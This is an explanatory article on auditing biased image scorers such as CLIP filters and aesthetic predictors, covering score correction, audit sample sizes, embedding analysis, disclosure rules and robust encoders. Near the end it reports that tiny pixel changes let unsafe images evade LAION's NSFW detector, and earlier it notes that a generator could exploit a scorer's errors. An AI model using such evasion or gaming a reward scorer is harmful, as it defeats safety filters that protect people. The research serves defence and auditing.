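It seems that an image generator can make attractive pictures and still follow prompts that ask for a different style. Google's Nano Banana made conventional pictures well and also showed the largest change in style when Guo and colleagues asked for an unbeautiful one. Preference tuning extends beyond a few research models. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 open-weight image generators on the LMArena leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had some form of preference tuning, three had none, and the documentation for the other five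 was unclear.

Their own proposal is to let attractiveness affect the score only when the prompt asks for it. For other prompts, they correct the score *S* using a predicted attractiveness *A*:

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose *β*₀ and *β*₁ to minimise

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. For each combination of generator and scorer, the team set the two numbers on 1,000 pictures and tested them on another 9,000. The correlation between HPSv3 and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, and no combination had a correlation above 0.11 after the change.

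The correction takes little compute because it doesn't retrain the scorer, but it depends on an attractiveness model that has its own biases and was right on only 81% of celebrity photographs. The team tested the correction only on finished pictures. A generator trained on the corrected score could learn to exploit the attractiveness model's errors instead. Changing the question that raters answer would address the problem earlier. The user study suggests that asking about fidelity helps, though participants who got that question still favoured attractive faces.

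## How encoder-based scorers can be audited

A developer who wants to correct a biased scorer has to measure the bias first. There are five main ways to do this, and each answers a different question:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates by group | The raw pool, the scores, the cutoff and group labels | How a filter changes the mix of the data | Whether the scorer or the source material causes a gap |
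| Scores on counterfactual images | A way to submit images for scoring | Whether the score responds to one attribute | How often this changes a real decision |
| Optimising against the scorer | The scorer's gradients or a great many queries, and usually a generator | Which changes raise the score | How much the generator contributes |
| Tracing the ratings | Rating records, code and documents | Who rated the images, and what question they answered | Whether those choices caused a particular bias |
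| Reading the embedding | The weights of the encoder and the head | Which features contribute to a score | Whether the auditor has named the features correctly |

### How many images a pass-rate audit needs

Suppose that a filter keeps 25% of one group's images and 28% of another's, roughly the gap between women and men in the DataComp audit. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a test at the 5% level, meaning one that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when no gap exists. The number of images needed from each group is

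$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 3,400 images per group. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple it.

Hong and colleagues had 2,444 faces labelled female and 3,070 labelled male. An audit with samples of that size would detect a true 3-point gap about 71% of the time. The faces came from 100,000 randomly chosen images, so at that rate an auditor would need about 140,000 images to find 3,400 faces labelled female.

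Comparing many groups requires more images per group. With 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level, an auditor should expect one false alarm even if the filter treats every group alike. Dividing the significance level by 20 guards against this, but each group then needs about 6,500 images.

Rare content is even harder to audit. In a sample of roughly 400,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues found 11 that came from adult and similar websites, had sexually explicit text and had passed the CLIP filter. They estimate that DataComp's full pool contains between 250,000 and 450,000 such pairs. They call this a 95% interval, but it looks more like a 68% interval. The usual calculation for a count of 11 gives a 95% interval of about 180,000 to 630,000.

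### What wrong labels do to the gap

The formula assumes that every image is in the right group. Let *a* be the share of images labelled as the first group that belong to the second, and *b* the share of images labelled as the second group that belong to the first. If these errors have nothing to do with whether an image passes, then

$$\text{observed gap}=(1-a-b)\,(p_1-p_2)$$

The errors mix the groups, so their pass rates move closer together. For the same true gap of 3 points:

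| Share of each labelled group that is wrong | Observed gap | Images needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 points | 3,400 |
| 5% | 2.7 points | 4,200 |
| 10% | 2.4 points | 5,300 |
| 20% | 1.8 points | 9,400 |

A labelling program can be accurate overall and still do badly on a small group. If a program labels 10,000 faces, 500 of them from a minority, and is right 95% of the time for everyone, it correctly labels 475 minority faces but also gives the minority label to 475 of the other 9,500. Half of the minority labels are then wrong, and a 3-point gap between the groups would appear as about 1.5 points.

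Hong and colleagues' CLIP-based method identified race correctly for 90.6% of 160 held-out portraits. Its gender labels matched Amazon Rekognition's for 95.4% of the web faces that both labelled. That comparison excludes about half of the 11,000 faces, which the CLIP-based method left out because their nearest neighbours disagreed. Those were probably the harder cases. The two programs could also agree because they make the same mistakes. A better check is to have people label a few hundred randomly chosen images, estimate *a* and *b* from those labels, and divide the observed gap by 1 − *a* − *b*.

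### Auditing an encoder with itself

That correction fails when labelling errors are correlated with the score, which is likely when the same encoder does the labelling and the scoring. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and half of each group are blurred. The filter passes 35% of the sharp pictures and 15% of the blurred ones in both groups, so the true pass rate is 25% for each. The labelling program makes no mistakes on sharp pictures but labels 30% of the blurred women as men.

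The group labelled female now has 500 sharp pictures and 350 blurred ones, with a pass rate of 26.8%. The group labelled male has 500 sharp and 650 blurred, with a pass rate of 23.7%. The auditor measures a gap of about 3 percentage points where none exists, and a larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in it.

Measuring a scorer's output with the same encoder can be even more misleading. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct 100 photographs, each from its embedding alone. They started with a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched the photograph's. With an ordinary CLIP model, the results looked like noise to a person, but their CLIP embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with those of the originals. When measured with DINO, an encoder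 trained only on images, the similarity was 0.07.

Scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable, but DINO's scores can be compared with one another. Reconstructions from two versions of CLIP that had been made harder to fool scored 0.43 and 0.49 on DINO, and people can recognise the subjects in them. An auditor who used only CLIP would have concluded that the noise was a nearly perfect copy.

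An audit can legitimately use the filter's own encoder to answer one question, which is whether the filter treats images differently depending on how that encoder groups them. Hong and colleagues present their CLIP-based labels as a record of how CLIP groups faces, not as the people's actual race or gender. Interpreted this way, their audit shows that the filter treats faces differently depending on whether CLIP associates them with women or men, but it can't establish by itself how the filter treats women.

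Self-reported labels help an audit only if they apply to the images being audited. Hong and colleagues and Abdel Magid and colleagues both started from the self-reported labels in the Chicago Face Database, but used CLIP to match new faces to those labels. Scoring the database's own portraits would avoid this step, but a few hundred uniform portraits poorly represent the variety of pictures on the web.

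Human raters can label ordinary web images. At an assumed five cents per judgement, three judgements on each of 6,800 faces would come to about $1,000, much less than the cost of training a generator. Raters record a person's perceived race or gender, which may differ from how that person identifies. Generated people have no identity to report, so an audit of their images can only use perceived labels.

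Abdel Magid and colleagues considered measuring skin tone instead of race, but found that the estimates changed too much with lighting and shading. Automatic skin-tone measurement therefore cannot easily replace CLIP's labels, especially when optimisation may brighten the picture.

Using several automatic judges helps if they are reasonably independent of one another. Many open CLIP models, including the ordinary ones that Croce and colleagues tested, have different weights from OpenAI's CLIP but were trained on LAION-2B, a set of image-text pairs filtered using OpenAI's CLIP. A more independent panel might combine an image-only encoder, a vision-language judge that doesn't use CLIP, and a sample of human judgements. If they disagree, the human sample is the best place to start looking for the reason.

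### From a score difference to a different decision

Counterfactual images avoid much of the labelling problem because the auditor knows which attribute was meant to change. They also allow smaller samples, since differences in setting, pose and lighting mostly cancel within each pair. Detecting a shift of one-tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 unrelated images per group, but about 310 matched pairs are enough if scores within a pair have a correlation of 0.8.

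Besides comparing scores, Abdel Magid and colleagues ranked the images within each matched set and averaged the ranks for each group. This picks up small but consistent preferences, though a group can rank first every time by a margin too small to matter.

The same bias in a scorer has a larger relative effect under a stricter cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and one group's scores are a tenth of a standard deviation higher than another's. A cutoff that keeps 30% of the lower-scoring group keeps 33.6% of the higher-scoring one, or 12% more. A cutoff that keeps 0.5% of the lower-scoring group keeps about 0.66% of the higher-scoring one, or a third more. An audit should therefore report results at the cutoffs that developers use.

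### Optimising against the scorer

Optimising a generator against a scorer over many steps can also make the scorer's small preferences add up. This is the most direct way to find such preferences, and it can reveal ones the auditor didn't think to test. It needs careful controls, because almost any change to the generator's starting noise changes the picture.

Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the reward for this reason. They also included a reward that measures only the amount of fine detail in an image. Because this reward has no training data, it gives a baseline for what the optimisation does without any learned preference about people. The team acknowledges that the baseline isn't perfectly neutral, since a preference for more or less detail could still favour some kinds of picture.

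The generator is harder to rule out as a source of bias because the experiments used fast generators, trained to imitate slower ones, that have their own biases. The search for starting images also sometimes failed to produce the intended person, so the groups began with unequal numbers of images. An auditor should repeat the test with several generators and report how many searches failed in each group.

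Croce and colleagues adjusted the pixels directly, without a generator. They also started from a caption instead of a photograph and searched for an image whose embedding matched the text. Ordinary CLIP again gave mostly noise, but the versions that were harder to fool produced recognisable paintings and public figures, which is evidence of what CLIP had memorised from its training data. Those versions had gone through extra training, so the pictures they produce are only indirect evidence about the original scorer.

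### Reading the embedding

An auditor with access to the weights can also look for the parts of an embedding that raise a score. The simplest tool is a concept vector. The vector for smiling, for example, is the average embedding of smiling faces minus the average embedding of matched faces that aren't smiling.

For a linear head such as LAION's aesthetic predictor, the dot product **w**·**v** of the head's weights **w** and this vector **v** equals the average difference in score between the two sets of faces. A concept vector therefore gives the same result as scoring the counterfactual images, provided that the embeddings are scaled in the same way. Auditors can't use it to find a bias for which they have no examples.

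A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe it as a method for breaking a network's internal representations into "seemingly interpretable features". It is a small network trained to rebuild each embedding **x** from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{d}_0+\sum_k z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

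Here **d**₀ is a fixed starting point, each **d**ₖ is a direction, and *z*ₖ measures how strongly it is present. A typical training loss is

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term favors an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the *z*ₖ at zero. The auditor then looks at the images in which a direction is strongest and gives the direction a name, such as "sunset" or "studio portrait".

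This works especially neatly with a linear head, because the score splits into the same parts:

$$s=(b+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_0)+\sum_k z_k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_k)+\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

If a direction named "sunset" has a strength of 0.3 in a picture and **w**·**d**ₖ is 2, the direction adds 0.6 points to the score. For a similarity filter, the caption's embedding takes the place of **w**, so the contributions change with each caption. The score of a reward model that combines text and image in several non-linear layers can't be broken down exactly in this way.

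The last term is the part of the score that the dictionary fails to explain. An autoencoder can rebuild embeddings well on average and still lose the small part that a particular head depends on, so an auditor should report this term for the specific scorer being audited. The names given to directions also need testing. A direction named "sunset" might respond to orange light instead, and testing it on a picture of an orange lamp would help to tell the two apart.

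### Access

Auditors need a filter's rejected images as well as its accepted ones to calculate pass rates. DataComp's raw pool includes the rejected images, but LAION-5B doesn't. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code, so others can repeat the audit of DataComp with different group labels.

Counterfactual tests require much less access, because an auditor can run them on a closed scorer that accepts an image and returns a number. If the scorer returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the auditor can't run some tests. François and colleagues give the example of average precision, which needs a detector's probabilities because it summarises accuracy over all possible thresholds. They add that developers with full control of their tools can avoid unexpected model updates. Such updates also affect auditors, who can't repeat a test if the provider has changed the scorer.

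Tracing the ratings depends on what people happened to save. In an unlisted video that Taylor and colleagues found, Schuhmann says that some of the code for preparing the aesthetic predictor's training data is lost. The surviving documents identify the groups of raters but not Schuhmann's reasons for choosing those datasets. To learn his reasons, Taylor and colleagues would have had to interview the people involved or observe their work.

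Commercial developers often disclose much less. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI's model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". A reader can't tell whether the filter measured similarity, beauty, safety or something else. An auditor with access only to the finished generator can measure what its images show but can't trace a bias in them to a filter.

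### What EU rules require

European law requires some disclosure about training data, but little about filters. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include large text-to-image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers the main sources of data, including the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content, and the measures taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

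The template doesn't require developers to name a similarity or aesthetic scorer, give its cutoff, or report the share of images it removed from any group. A list of domains can't replace this information, because two developers could scrape the same websites and end up with very different images if one used a stricter filter.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models goes further, with a documentation form on which developers describe how they selected and processed the data and what methods, if any, they used to deal with identifiable biases. But the form is mainly for regulators and companies that build on the model, not for the public. Developers can also complete it with a general description that leaves out pass rates. An outside auditor would still lack the numbers needed to repeat an audit like the one of DataComp.

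### What a scorer's documentation should contain

A useful record can be short. Most of the entries for DataComp's similarity filter are already public, although it took outside researchers to measure the pass rates and several of the failures:

| Entry | DataComp's similarity filter |
|---|---|
| Encoder | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on English text |
| Purpose | Selecting data to train new CLIP models |
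| Cutoff | Cosine of 0.243, which keeps the top 30% |
| How the developers chose it | Best average over 38 recognition and retrieval tasks; no test of image generation |
| Human ratings | None |
| Pass rates | English captions 48%, all others about 20%; faces labelled female 25%, male 28%, using CLIP's own labels |
| Known failures | Overrates captions printed in the image; rejects some accurate captions |

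The encoder entry should identify the exact weights and how the program resizes and crops images, since two models with the same name can give different scores. Pass rates should come with the number of images, the source of the group labels and their estimated error.

The record for a head or preference model should also include how many people supplied the ratings, how the developer recruited them, what they were asked, and how much of the data came from the most active raters. For a reward model, it should also describe how images change when a generator is optimised against the model for a long time, because accuracy on a fixed set of images doesn't measure this.

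Taylor and colleagues also recommend that developers label their scores as descriptive measures, such as photorealism, instead of a universal measure of beauty. A developer could then choose realism for one product and something else for another. Developers would also need to test whether the new name is accurate, since "photorealism" describes LAION's predictor only roughly.

Good records are much easier to write at the time than to reconstruct later. Taylor and colleagues struggled to find the logo ratings, which were technically public, because the announcement of the predictor didn't link to them. The dataset had only 40 downloads in the month before they checked.

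Disclosing how a detector works can help people evade it, but keeping its head secret offers limited protection when the encoder is already public. Croce and colleagues altered unsafe images so that LAION's NSFW detector would miss them, changing each colour value by no more than 8 steps out of 255. The detector still caught 28.2% of the altered images when they used only the public CLIP encoder, and none when they also used the detector's head.

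### Keeping scores as tags

Developers can make later audits easier by storing scores with the data instead of deleting everything below a cutoff. At two bytes each, scores for the roughly 50 billion pairs that LAION started with would need only about 100 gigabytes. Links and captions for the rejected pairs would take much more, perhaps 10 terabytes if each pair averages 200 bytes.

The greater drawback is the risk of misuse. A public list of links with high scores for sexual content helps researchers find abuse material, as it did with LAION-5B, but it can also help people who want such material. A developer has to remove illegal images whatever it decides about tags. It could keep a random sample of the other rejected pairs for vetted researchers to use. One in 10,000 of LAION's rejected pairs would be about 4.5 million, enough to compare pass rates for all but the rarest groups.

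### Encoders that are harder to fool

Better documentation doesn't stop someone from altering an image to change its score. Croce and colleagues tested a defence that retrains the encoder on altered images. For each training image **x**, the program searches for the small change **δ** that moves the embedding furthest from its original position, then adjusts the encoder to bring it back:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\lVert\phi_{\text{orig}}(\mathbf{x})-\phi(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\big\rVert^2$$

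Here *φ*_orig is the original image encoder, *φ* is the new one, and *ε* limits the change to each colour value. The text encoder stays the same, so the new model can replace ordinary CLIP without other changes. Training took only two passes through ImageNet.

To detect unsafe images, they compared each picture with a small set of labelled examples and gave it the label of the closest match. They then tested altered images, some designed to make unsafe pictures look safe and some to do the reverse:

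| Detector | Safe images accepted | Unsafe images caught | Altered safe images accepted | Altered unsafe images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION's detector and robust CLIP together | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

The combined detector rejects an image if either part classifies it as unsafe. It catches more of the altered unsafe images than the other detectors do, but wrongly rejects 10.4% of ordinary safe ones, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. On a dataset the size of LAION-5B, rejecting an extra 8.6% would remove about 500 million harmless images. The combined detector would also be easy to sabotage, because an attacker could alter safe images so that it rejects more than 90% of them.

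The robust encoder was less accurate than ordinary CLIP at classifying unaltered images. But when judging which of two pictures looked more like a third, it matched people's choices in 90.6% of cases, compared with 87.2% for ordinary CLIP. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training makes the encoder rely less on details that people can't see.

The new encoder is more robust to tiny changes, but that probably doesn't make it fairer. It learns to reproduce the original embeddings, so there is little reason to expect CLIP's social associations to fade. It might make a better reward model, since it would be harder for a generator to raise the score with invisible changes, but Croce and colleagues leave its use in guiding generators to future work.
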